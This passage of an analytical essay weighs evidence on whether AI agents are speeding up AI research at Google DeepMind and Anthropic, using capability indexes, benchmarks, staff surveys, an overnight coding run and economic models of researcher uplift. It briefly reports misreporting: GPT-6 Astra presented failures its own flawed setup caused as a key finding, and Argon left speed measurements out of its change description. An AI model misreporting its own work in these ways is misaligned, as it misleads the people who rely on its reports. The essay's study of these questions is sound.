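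Epoch AI links the change to reasoning models and the developments that came with them, such as heavier use of reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success. People could have made these advances without AI doing any of their research. The analysis is therefore good evidence that AI progress can change pace quickly, but it provides no evidence that AI sped up AI research, which is the question that matters for Google's finding.

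Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up outside programming and math. The three measures that show a speedup mostly cover those fields, where a computer can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning works best. The WeirdML results give some support to this warning, because the test allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training hasn't focused on. The support is weak because the test covers only about a year of models from before the change.

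Google probably can't settle the matter yet by running the same analysis on its own scores. Epoch AI's method requires at least four or five models to fit a curve, and then more models to test the prediction. Evidence about a change in the spring of 2026 would only be starting to accumulate by October.

### Research that hasn't reached a released model

The News International, which takes the 75% figure to cover the laboratory's own code, reports that the share of code changes made mostly by AI at Google rose from about 44% in April 2026 to 91% in September. If AI-written code speeds up research at all, most of the effect should appear after April.

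But a model's score reflects research that people did long before its release. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, said in interviews in November that each generation of Gemini draws on at least a year of research, according to DeepTech. The laboratory had picked the directions behind its recent gains six or seven months earlier, around April or May. Argon is therefore largely based on research done before AI made most of the code changes. Faster research over the summer might not affect a released model until 2027.

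Kavukcuoglu also said that there had been a large gap between Google's internal and public models before Argon came out, that it narrowed as Google released new models, and that it might widen again within two or three months. A trend drawn through released models therefore reflects both the progress of the research and the company's decisions about what to release. If Google holds back a strong model for a few months, its progress looks slower during the wait and faster at the release, even if the speed of the research stays the same.

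Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could have argued that Mythos was a one-off jump and that the pace hadn't otherwise changed. That argument no longer worked once the internal models were included.

On 29 November, about six weeks after the Argon report found "no significant end-to-end acceleration", the Financial Times published an interview in which Kavukcuoglu credited recursive self-improvement with a major part in the laboratory's recent gains and faster releases. These statements seem to conflict, but they could both be true if the acceleration came after the report's data ended, or if "major" covers many helpful tools that together increased the overall pace by 10% or 20%. Google also had reason to avoid suggesting a runaway process in a safety report, and to emphasize its advanced technology in an interview about regaining the lead.

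The faster releases are poor evidence of faster research. Google launched four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, but DeepTech points out that the last, Neon, wasn't its strongest. A company can release four models of different sizes and prices from one round of research. In its analysis, Epoch AI guarded against mistaking more frequent releases for faster progress when ability is rising at the same rate as before.

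In a podcast that Google DeepMind published on 19 November, Kavukcuoglu gave more specific evidence, saying that AI agents now control part of the computing power for developing the next Gemini and use it to run experiments themselves. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) reports that Google didn't disclose how large that part is, or how much of the recent gain came from automating research. The GCI can't show how much came from automation either.

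## Which research tasks agents can do and where people are still needed

Tests on individual research tasks come closer than a trend line through finished models to showing how much of the work AI did. Lee's essay describes three such sources: a benchmark of engineering tasks, a set of agent runs, and a survey of Google's research leaders. They largely agree that agents do best when someone has already defined the task and a computer can check the answer. People still make most of the decisions about what to try and what a result means.

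### Google RE-Bench

Google RE-Bench is an internal set of 74 realistic machine learning engineering tasks, distinct from METR's RE-Bench, which is older and much smaller. According to Lee, Argon succeeded in about half of its runs, compared with 27% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, a smaller and slightly older Google model. A gap that wide would rarely arise by chance, even if each model had tried each task only once.

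An agent with a 50% success rate might solve 37 of the 74 tasks every time and never solve the other 37. A researcher who learned which tasks it could solve could hand over that half of the work without checking the results. If the agent instead solved every task half the time, the researcher would have to check everything it produced.

However, the unreliable agent has an advantage because it can try again. If each independent attempt has a 50% chance of success, at least one of four attempts will succeed 94% of the time. This helps a great deal when a computer can score the four results and keep the best. But if a researcher has to read four programs to find the one that works, writing the program by hand may be quicker. Argon is probably somewhere between these two agents, and the average doesn't show where.

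The benchmark also leaves out much of the work of choosing a research question and designing an experiment. Google staff had already chosen the 74 tasks, defined success and set up the scoring. A model could therefore score 100% on Google RE-Bench and still be unable to choose which experiment a laboratory should run next.

### Success on longer tasks

Lee also reports 1,389 agent runs, in which success fell as the tasks got longer. These were probably real jobs that people at Google gave to agents, rather than attempts at the benchmark, because Naam describes the company's figures as data on how its staff actually use AI. Also, 1,389 isn't a multiple of 74, as it would be if agents had attempted each of the benchmark's 74 tasks equally often, though Google might have thrown out a few broken attempts.

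Longer jobs fail more often because they give an agent more chances to make a fatal mistake. If an agent had a 2% chance of making one in every stretch of work that would take a person ten minutes, it would finish 89% of one-hour tasks, 38% of eight-hour tasks and fewer than 1% of tasks that fill a 40-hour week. Real agents notice and fix some of their mistakes, so their success rate should fall more slowly. An agent that catches most of its errors can work for a very long time, which is one reason small improvements in reliability sometimes look like sudden jumps in ability.

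A time horizon like METR's sums up such a curve in one number, though Naam required a success rate of 80% instead of 50%. For comparison, Naam used the models' scores on Epoch AI's general index to estimate the horizons they would get on METR's tests. These estimates were 41 times as long as the horizon from Google's internal data and 33 times as long as the one from OpenAI's. So if a Google model were estimated to complete eight-hour tasks 80% of the time, its horizon in the internal data would be about 12 minutes.

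Naam concludes that real work is much messier than the benchmarks, and that forecasts of imminent superintelligence rely on the wrong charts. The messiness is surely part of the explanation, since a colleague's request may leave out much of what the agent needs to know, while a benchmark task comes with complete instructions.

Some of the 41-fold gap may come from how it was measured. The converted horizon is an estimate, and because horizons grow exponentially, a small error in a model's index score becomes a large error in hours. The two sources may also count time differently. A researcher who has worked on a program for three years might fix a bug in 20 minutes that would take a skilled outsider most of a day. If Google timed its own researchers and a benchmark timed outsiders, the same bug would be a short task in one and a long task in the other. A researcher can also reject working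 code for being hard to maintain, while an automatic test would pass it. Only a very large error could explain the whole gap, but the true gap could be much smaller than 41-fold.

### What the research leaders reported

Google also asked twelve of its senior research leaders how far AI had automated their field. According to Lee, they said AI can take over work that is well specified and easy to check, but they did not regard choosing ideas, designing experiments or diagnosing training failures as automated.

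Working out why a training run is failing is usually harder than ordinary debugging, which agents do well. Suppose a large model trains normally for nine days and then its error starts to climb. A faulty chip could be corrupting the calculations, the training text might contain a bad patch, or the model may be adjusting itself in steps that are too large. Several of these causes can look the same on a graph, and the only way to test an explanation may be to rerun training from day eight, which takes another day of expensive chip time. An agent can easily write the code for that test, but a person has to judge which explanation is worth testing, with no answer key to check that judgment against.

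The leaders' division of tasks matches the limits of reinforcement learning, which is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review, gives choosing a new research direction as an example. A company can't reward a model millions of times for research ideas that take six months to confirm, as it can for code that passes its tests.

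That explanation comes from journalists, though, not from Google's leaders, who listed ideas, experiments and training failures. Discussions of AI research often add scarce chips, slow review of AI's work and the messiness of real projects. All of these may matter, but they are different kinds of limit. A shortage of chips would slow down even a laboratory with no people in it, so it doesn't show where people are needed. Slow review does involve human judgment, but it can get worse as AI improves, since better agents produce more for people to read.

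### How much weight twelve answers can bear

METR has criticized a similar survey at Anthropic. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating R&D, and it cited a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the results provided little evidence about the overall risk. It objected to the small sample, the overly coarse questions and the way they were framed. Earlier METR research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one person's missing answer as a "no".

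A slip like that would matter at Google too, because each of the twelve leaders makes up more than 8% of the sample. Even if the twelve had been drawn at random from a larger group and had all agreed, about a fifth of that group could still disagree with them. They were all senior researchers rather than a random sample, and senior researchers spend much of their time choosing ideas and judging experiments. The survey therefore found that they think AI can't yet do their own work. They may well be right, since they know that work well, but junior researchers who use agents to suggest experiments might have answered differently.

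Coarse questions are easier to fix. A researcher who made even one design decision last month is likely to answer no to "Has AI automated experiment design?" It would be better to ask how many of the last ten experiments started from an AI's design, and how much of each design the researcher changed. The answers could show a gradual shift long before anyone would call the work automated. METR similarly criticized Anthropic's argument for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

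People are also poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. In 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers working on open-source projects they knew well, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with the AI tools of early 2025, as *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* (2026) recounts, yet the programmers believed afterward that AI had made them about 20% faster.

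Those tools are long out of date, so the 19% slowdown is no guide to agents in late 2026. But people may still overestimate how much AI helps them. If so, this bias would have inflated the estimates Google's leaders gave, which makes their fairly modest answers a little more believable. This inference is tentative, because a leader judging a whole laboratory isn't in the same position as a programmer judging an afternoon's work.

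Repeating the trial has become difficult. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes developers who keep some tasks out of the experiment because they expect AI to speed them up. If those are the tasks on which AI helps most, the trial underestimates AI's effect. Many developers also run several agents at once, and timing each task separately misses the time this saves. Suppose a task takes a programmer 90 minutes by hand and two hours with an agent. The agent is slower on each task, but a programmer who runs three agents at once finishes three tasks in two hours instead of four and a half.

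METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 4.6 despite its objections to the survey, because other evidence supported the same conclusion. Google's survey should also be judged alongside other evidence. On its own, it is decent evidence about which tasks still need people but poor evidence about how much faster or slower the research is going. The leaders' list will be more convincing if people outside Google find that agents fail at the same things.

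### Open-ended work outside Google

Epoch AI gave models jobs that its employees do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and graded the results by the standards it applies to people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back all of their work if an employee had submitted it.

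The models could propose promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could carry out. One failure closely resembles what Google's leaders described. In a pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set too low a limit on the length of their answers, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then reported these failures, which its own setup had caused, as a key finding about the models' abilities. The code ran without errors, but the experiment was badly designed, and a mistake like this would waste weeks if nobody caught it.

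Agents sometimes succeed at Epoch AI's work. Hong and colleagues dropped one narrow task with a clear result, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on the first try. Epoch AI now partly automates that step.

In November, Epoch AI repeated the exercise with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task, but Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged only 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch AI's index of general ability. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. These weaknesses were much the same as in October, but the best score had risen 17 points in a few weeks. If the two rounds were comparable, the leaders' list could go out of date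 quickly.

Epoch AI studies AI models and doesn't build them, so none of this directly tests the work inside Google DeepMind. METR's latest tests are closer to that work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported the results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and warned that the abilities being tested were becoming harder to measure. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that on tasks with checkable answers, recent models can finish work that would take a person about a week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows tenfold in a year.

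METR also added tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models had to design new tests of AI ability. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. Designing such a test is very close to designing an experiment, since a good test has to measure something worth knowing and rule out other explanations for a high score. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

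However, a score of zero useful designs is hard to interpret. A researcher's yes-or-no judgment can't show whether the models were one good revision away from a useful test or nowhere near it. It also can't show improvement until a model produces its first useful design. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the open-ended tasks and wasn't surprised that models fell short on them, but said much more work was needed to understand the gap.

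Google's leaders, Epoch AI and METR used quite different methods and found agents weak at roughly the same tasks, which supports the list better than the survey alone would. None of them measured how much time a researcher saves by working with an agent that gets a design two thirds right.

### Reviewing an overnight run

Even when a computer can check most of an agent's work, a person may have to decide whether to accept it. Weale, Yang and Biernat (2026), in *Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon*, describe an example from Google Cloud. They asked Argon to make the Agent Development Kit (ADK), Google's open-source software for building agents, "add no noticeable overhead to any agent", without telling it where the delays were. The ADK has about 205,000 lines of code in nearly 800 files.

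In a first run of about two hours, Argon spent 70 minutes measuring and reading before it edited any of the ADK's code, and it found real savings. But it lacked context about how the team worked. It slightly changed a data format that outside programs rely on, ran only 216 of the nearly 17,000 tests, and left the speed measurements out of its description of the changes.

The team responded by giving Argon access to its guidelines for contributors. It also switched on a mode that reminds the agent of its goal when a long run exceeds its working memory. Argon started again at 9:11 p.m. and worked unattended for 11 hours. It read 12 guideline files and timed the software on four kinds of job before changing anything. It was still checking its work three minutes before the end, when it found a bug, fixed it and reran all 16,892 tests.

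By morning there was one pull request, with six optimizations spread over 32 files. Reviewers shipped two and rejected four. One of the accepted changes stops the ADK from copying an entire conversation when a program asks for only part of it. The other loads large components only when a program needs them. The ADK now spends about 40% less time preparing each step of a long session, and starts up 21% faster. (The 40% applies to the ADK's own preparation, so an agent that spends most of its time waiting for a model's answers will speed up by much less.)

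All six proposals had presumably passed the tests, so the reviewers must have cared about something the tests didn't cover. It may have been a problem like the one in the first run, where a changed data format could pass every test in the ADK and still break a customer's program. Someone who knows how people use the software can spot that kind of problem, but it takes time.

Suppose an agent makes six proposals a night, only two of them good, and a reviewer needs 40 minutes for each proposal. Reviewing all six takes four hours, or two hours per accepted change. If the agent runs every weeknight, its proposals fill half of the reviewer's 40-hour week. A second agent would fill the other half, and a third would only create a backlog. At that point, making the agents write code twice as fast wouldn't help, but improving their judgment about what to propose would. If all six proposals were good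 enough to accept, the same hours of review would yield three times as many improvements.

One remedy is to have AI do the reviewing as well, which will probably help with routine faults such as missing tests. But Hong found that models preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a serious defect in a reviewer.

The ADK run was also a showcase for a new product, and one of the three people who wrote about it works in marketing. It dealt with ordinary software, where speed is easy to measure, and not research on models. A typical research job might go worse. But the system ran unattended overnight for 11 hours and gave engineers two useful improvements. Tracing the same problems through the code themselves might have taken them days. People still chose the goal, wrote the guidelines after the first run went wrong, and threw out most of the proposals.

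### Whether agents "further accelerated" Gemini 3.8 Flash

In September 2026, a month before the Argon report, Google said that agent loops had "further accelerated" Gemini 3.8 Flash. In an agent loop, an agent repeatedly makes a change, tests it and uses the result to choose the next change. This is a natural way to speed up the part of model development that consists of trying many small variations and keeping whichever scores best. The word "further" implies that something was already accelerating the work.

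This statement and "no significant end-to-end acceleration" came too close together for a change in the laboratory to explain why they seem to conflict. Both can be true, because an agent loop can speed up one stage of a project without doing much for the rest. If loops halved a month of tuning in a six-month project, the team would finish two weeks early. It could truthfully say that agents had accelerated the model, even though the company's research as a whole was not significantly faster.

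The GCI gives some reason to prefer this reading. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored almost exactly what the existing trend implied for September, and it would probably have scored higher if the loops had greatly accelerated the whole process. But this evidence is limited, because a small model like Flash has more difficulty staying on a trend that large models helped to set. Agents may have helped it do so, as may better training methods that people devised.

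The statements would conflict if Google meant that agents had made the entire development of Gemini 3.8 Flash much faster. Google gave no number or baseline for "further accelerated", so the phrase could mean that or a far smaller speedup. Companies also have a strong incentive to choose the stronger verb in a launch announcement. Google could resolve this by publishing how many weeks the loops saved and at which stage of the work.

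## Why faster coding need not speed up research much

If agents halve a month of tuning in a six-month project, the other five months still take five months. Computer engineers call the general rule Amdahl's law. When coding takes a fraction *p* of the total time and becomes *k* times faster, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p* / *k*)

Here 1 − *p* is the time that everything else takes, and *p* / *k* is the time that coding takes after the change.

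Suppose a research project takes ten weeks, including five weeks of coding. If AI makes coding four times as fast, the coding takes one and a quarter weeks and the whole project takes six and a quarter, so the project goes 1.6 times as fast. If coding were ten times as fast, the project would go 1.8 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the other five weeks would remain, so the project could never go more than twice as fast. If coding took only three of the original ten weeks, the limit would be 1.43 times as fast.

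The fraction *p* is the share of research time that coding took before AI, and *k* depends on how long people now need to get the same code. Google's 75% is neither of these, and Google has not published either number.

Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* uses Amdahl's law to explain what happened when the company's code output rose sharply. Claude wrote code faster than people could review it, so review became a new bottleneck. Employees also came up with far more ideas and tools than the company could pursue.

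The limit can rise, because AI can do some of the slow steps too. If it also did half of the remaining work in the ten-week project, *p* would rise from 0.5 to 0.75 and the limit from 2 to 4. Anthropic, for example, already has Claude check every proposed change to its code. A test found that this check would have caught about a third of the bugs that caused past failures of Anthropic's chatbot site.

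Amdahl's law also assumes that people keep doing the same work. A researcher who can get a program in minutes may test five versions of an idea instead of one. The extra tests may be useful, but estimating how useful takes a different model.

### From eight times the code to 2.8 times the research

From 2021 to 2024, the amount of code that Anthropic's contributors merged (added to the shared codebase once finished) per person per day stayed flat. It rose to 2.5 times that level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026, and eight times in the second. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it is based on the number of lines, regardless of their quality.

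Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, worked out what the eightfold rise would imply for researcher uplift. The simplest version of the model uses what economists call a Cobb–Douglas function:

research output = code^*β* × other work^(1 − *β*)

If code output rises by a factor *M* and the amount of other work stays the same, research output rises by a factor of *M*^*β*, where *β* is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI. If they spent half their time coding, each doubling of code output multiplies research output by about 1.4, so an eightfold rise multiplies it by 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

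The result depends heavily on *β*. Kwa used a half because it was roughly the median of the values people said were reasonable. If coding took only 30% of researchers' time, the same eightfold rise would give an uplift of 1.9.

An uplift of 2.8 is above the limit of 2 that Amdahl's law sets when coding is half the job, because the two models value extra code differently. Under Amdahl's law every project needs a fixed amount of code, so a laboratory that finishes twice as many projects can use only twice as much code. Anthropic's staff produced eight times as much. Either much of the extra code was useful in some other way, such as letting people run more tests on each idea, or much of it was wasted. Kwa's model treats the extra code as useful, though each further line is worth less than the one before.

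### Why it hardly matters whether code can replace other work

Code and other research work might be complements, like left and right shoes, so that more of one is little use without more of the other. Or they might be substitutes, like butter and margarine. Economists measure how easily one thing can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, *σ*. It is zero for left and right shoes, large for butter and margarine, and 1 in the Cobb–Douglas function.

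One would expect the answer to depend heavily on *σ*. It doesn't, as Kwa's results for an eightfold rise in code show:

| Elasticity *σ* | Speed-up of coding per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

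The amount of code a person produces is their hourly speed multiplied by the hours they spend coding. If code and other work are complements, sensible researchers respond to faster coding by spending less time on it, since they soon have all the code they can use. When *σ* is 0.5, they would produce eight times as much code only if coding became 23 times faster. Coding would then take 17% of their week instead of 50%, and they would put the time they save into other work.

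If coding can substitute for other research work, researchers spend nearly all their time coding, because it has become the most productive thing they can do. They then need to code only about five times as fast to produce eight times as much code. Each line adds more to the research than in the other case, but AI has reduced the time needed to write it by less, and these two differences roughly cancel.

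They cancel almost exactly because the rise happened to be about eightfold. For small changes in *σ* around 1, the change in the logarithm of the uplift is proportional to

(ln *M*)² / 2 − ln *M*

which is zero when *M* is e², or about 7.4. At other sizes the choice of *σ* matters more. For a fourfold rise in code, the same model gives an uplift of 2.1 if *σ* is 0.5 and 1.9 if it is 2. Those results are about 15% apart, compared with 6% for the eightfold rise. This is still a small difference next to the uncertainty about *β*.

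Kwa also concludes from the model that *σ* is at least 0.5. If *σ* were zero, the model would reduce to Amdahl's law, and code output could at most double however fast coding became. If *σ* were 0.3, Anthropic's researchers would be spending 3.5% of their time on code, which Kwa considers implausibly low.

Another version accounts for AI helping less with code where mistakes have serious consequences, such as the code for a large training run, than with throwaway scripts. This lowers the uplift to between 2.3 and 2.7.

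### Adding computing power

Since experiments also need chips, the R&D speed-up is smaller than the researcher uplift. Kwa converts one into the other with a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization:

R&D speed-up = labor^0.55 × compute^0.45

Labor is the researcher uplift, and compute is the growth factor of the computing power for experiments. The exponents add up to 1, so doubling both inputs doubles the pace of research. If computing power stays fixed, an uplift of 2.83 gives a speed-up of 2.83^0.55, or about 1.8, and doubling the pace would take an uplift of about 3.5.

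The formula, which Greenblatt explains in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, covers only the discovery of better methods. Greenblatt estimates that this accounts for about two thirds of AI progress and that larger training runs account for the rest. If AI makes the first part 1.77 times as fast and leaves the second unchanged, overall progress is 2/3 × 1.77 + 1/3, or about 1.5 times as fast. Google's General Capability Index reflects both parts, so the lower number is the right one to compare with it.

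The exponents are educated guesses. Greenblatt finds it somewhat plausible that they are 0.7 for labor and 0.3 for computing power, but also that they are 0.3 for labor and 0.7 for computing power. An uplift of 2.8 becomes a speed-up of 2.1 with the first pair and 1.4 with the second.

The form of the equation is also open to dispute. In Greenblatt's version, enough labor can make up for any shortage of chips. In other versions, progress hits a ceiling. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* calculates how fast software progress could become with unlimited research labor and a fixed supply of chips. The result ranges from 2 to about 100 times today's pace, depending on which economic estimate of substitutability one uses, and is about 6 times with a value that Epoch AI used. The choice of estimate matters a great deal for a runaway process but much less for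 an uplift below 3. With Epoch AI's value, an uplift of 2.8 gives a speed-up of 1.7 instead of 1.8.

Anthropic appears to use a far more pessimistic conversion from staff output to research progress than Greenblatt does. In March 2026 it polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with its Mythos model as they would without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. It also estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it saw, which Greenblatt reads as about 40. Under Greenblatt's formula, an uplift of 5.3 would be enough. Greenblatt also doubted that the true uplift was close to 4, and put it at about 1.55.

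### A fourfold rise in code

Applying the same calculations to a laboratory like Google's gives only an illustration, because nobody outside Google knows how much its code output has grown. A fourfold rise is a convenient assumption, since output would have grown that much if AI writes 75% of the code and people still write as much by hand as they did before.

When coding is half of the work, writing four times as much code gives an uplift of 2. That becomes an R&D speed-up of 2^0.55, or about 1.5.

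The fourfold rise in code should be discounted because AI writes wordier code. In METR's 2025 trial with open-source programmers, ten of them completed tasks both with and without AI, and their changes contained about 1.83 times as many lines when they could use it. Dividing the fourfold rise by 1.83 leaves 2.2 times as much code of the kind written without AI, which implies an uplift of about 1.5 and a speed-up of about 1.2.

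| Case | Code output | Researcher uplift | R&D speed-up | Overall AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, as reported | 8 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Anthropic, less wordiness | 4.4 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Hypothetical laboratory | 4 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Hypothetical laboratory, less wordiness | 2.2 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The last column applies Greenblatt's two-thirds rule. Much of the gain disappears at every step, so the hypothetical laboratory quadruples its code but makes progress 20% or 30% faster. A gain of that size over a few months would be hard to see in Google's index, so Google could have increased its code output very greatly and still seen no significant acceleration.

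*My picture of the present in AI* (2026), which Greenblatt wrote in April before Anthropic announced Mythos, gives similar numbers without counting code. Greenblatt guessed that AI made engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times as productive, and that this sped up overall AI progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.2. The guess for Google DeepMind was much lower, because its models were then worse at coding and its staff probably used them less. Greenblatt acknowledged that the staff might mostly be using Anthropic's models, which would raise the figure. These estimates aren't independent support for the formula, since Greenblatt supplied both, and they predate Argon by half a year.

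### How the estimate could be wrong

The discount for wordiness rests on very little data. METR's trial had only ten programmers, so the true factor could be anywhere from 1.2 to 2.6, and they used AI from early 2025. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains more than about a factor of two at Anthropic. AI already wrote most of the company's code when output was 2.5 times the old level, and newer models don't seem much wordier than earlier ones, so the later rise to eight times must mostly have another cause. A laboratory could settle this without much work by having AI remove every unnecessary line from samples of old and new code and comparing how much is left.

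Some code does something new that hardly matters. Kwa's examples from METR include building a tool that diagrams how a project's tasks depend on one another, and redoing a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check. Economists sometimes call such jobs "Cadillac tasks", because people take them on only once they take little time. If AI turns a 25-hour job into a one-hour job and someone thinks it worth the hour, the result is worth at least one hour of ordinary work, but it may be worth far less than 25.

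Anthropic reports that in April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. But nobody would have assigned a person to it for that long, so the fixes were probably worth less to the company than four years of an engineer's time.

This affects how people answer survey questions. *My picture of the present in AI* distinguishes between how many times as long this week's work would take without AI and how many times as fast a person would have to work without AI to be just as well off. Only the second measures uplift. Greenblatt guessed that the first might be 3 to 20 but the second only 1.6, because people have shifted toward the tasks where AI helps most.

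Kwa's model also assumes that researchers divide their time sensibly, and the whole inference depends on this. Suppose code and other work are like left and right shoes. A researcher who goes on coding for half of every week, because it has become fun or because colleagues admire the output, could then produce eight times as much code but no more research than before, an uplift of 1. The eightfold rise in lines could therefore mean either that the extra code is valuable or that people are wasting time on it. Anthropic notes that it doesn't reward people for writing more lines, which removes one motive for waste but not the others.

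Anthropic's research may also have gained much less than the company-wide average suggests if most of the extra code went into products such as Claude Code. Google's 75% figure has the same problem if it covers the whole company.

Kwa acknowledges that others at METR disagree and quotes one, Nate Rush. Rush found a twofold uplift plausible but thought Kwa had concluded too much from one metric, when no single metric can currently give the full picture. Rush argued that if AI's code is 1.5 times as wordy and half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5 times than eight. By Kwa's formula, the uplift would then be about 1.6 and the R&D speed-up about 1.3.

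One correction would raise the estimate, because the calculation counts only AI's help with code. If AI also made the rest of a researcher's work 1.3 times as productive, the uplift at Anthropic would rise from 2.8 to 3.2. Kwa's best guess, after weighing all of this, is about 2.5.

### What happened when programmers produced more

Two large studies from 2026 followed programmers as they adopted AI tools and tracked what happened to the code after it was written. Neither covered AI research, but they give some idea of how much of an increase in code carries through to the later steps.

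In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The average developer's monthly pull requests more than doubled, from 21 in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026.

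AI may not have caused the whole increase. He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change over the same months among developers whose AI use stayed the same. By this method, AI use accounts for a rise of about 1.5 times. The rest of the increase happened across all developers at once in early 2026, and AI might have caused that too. Developers gained only about 12% when they first started using the tools, and more as they used them more. The gain was 44% in newer projects and 12% in older ones, though the figure for older projects is statistically uncertain.

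The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the developers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces to reach the target. But the number of pull requests tripled while the number of people reviewing them grew by half, so each reviewer's load doubled. As AI reviewers took over some of the reviewing, the share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a person commented on in writing fell from 39% to 21%.

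This is an example of Amdahl's law, except that the company got around the bottleneck by having people review less. So far this doesn't seem to have caused problems, because the share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise. But some problems, such as code that nobody understands well enough to modify, would take longer to appear. He and colleagues also had no measure of what the added code was worth, so the study can't show whether the company's products improved faster.

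There are signs of the same shift in AI research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI research projects on GitHub and found that people reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no trace of AI. The rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with traces of AI, though weighting the results by contributor removed this gap. The rate fell below 30% for contributors whom the paper calls "fleet operators". Even before coding agents existed, only about half of that group's pull requests got a review, so AI can't be the whole reason for the low rate.

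Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tracked more than 100,000 GitHub developers from the code they wrote to the software they released. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. Together, three generations of tools increased commits (saved bundles of related code changes) by 180% but releases by only 30%.

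The effect shrinks almost steadily from one stage to the next. These are the increases for autocompletion tools and for interactive agents, which write code while the developer watches:

| Stage | Autocompletion | Interactive agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% |
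| Releases | 10% | 20% |

A rise of 741% means 8.4 times as many lines of code, which is very close to Anthropic's figure. Under Kwa's square-root rule, output would be 2.9 times as high, but releases rose to only 1.2 times their old level. If a researcher's uplift were that small, R&D would be about 1.1 times as fast.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to Kwa. Each release may contain more than it used to, which a count of releases would miss. Releases also come out some time after their code is written, and the data end in December 2025, before the models behind most of Anthropic's increase came out. But there is little sign that the extra software was valuable. The number of new iPhone apps rose from at most 50,000 a month to about 100,000, while total use of new apps stayed flat. On the three app stores where Demirer and colleagues could measure use, a growing share of new apps had almost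 no users.

Demirer and colleagues used the shrinking gains from autocompletion to estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort that the next stage needs. At that value the two are strong complements, like left and right shoes, so more of one adds little without more of the other. Their fitted model implies that even an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by less than 10% if AI helped only with writing lines. Agents raised releases by more than that because they also help with later stages, such as preparing pull requests.

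Kwa put the elasticity at 0.5 or higher. At 0.25, Kwa's model could explain Anthropic's eightfold rise only if coding had become about 270 times as fast and took 1.5% of researchers' time, which is implausible. The two elasticities don't measure quite the same thing, because Demirer and colleagues held human effort at each stage fixed, while Kwa let researchers move their time to where it was most useful. If the lower value is still about right for AI research, much of Anthropic's new code must be wordy or of little use.

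AI may help more with research than with released software. An experiment's code often has to work only once, for one person, and Greenblatt notes that unreliable and poorly understood code isn't catastrophic for much of AI research. A laboratory can therefore skip much of the review and polishing that held back the programmers on GitHub. But it still has to wait for chips and decide which of its many quickly coded experiments to run on them.

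## What an outside assessment found at Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, just over three weeks after the Argon report, METR published an assessment of Anthropic that reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Google's. Most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the gain. This claim covers only well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. News coverage made it sound broader. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

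### Eleven weeks at the company

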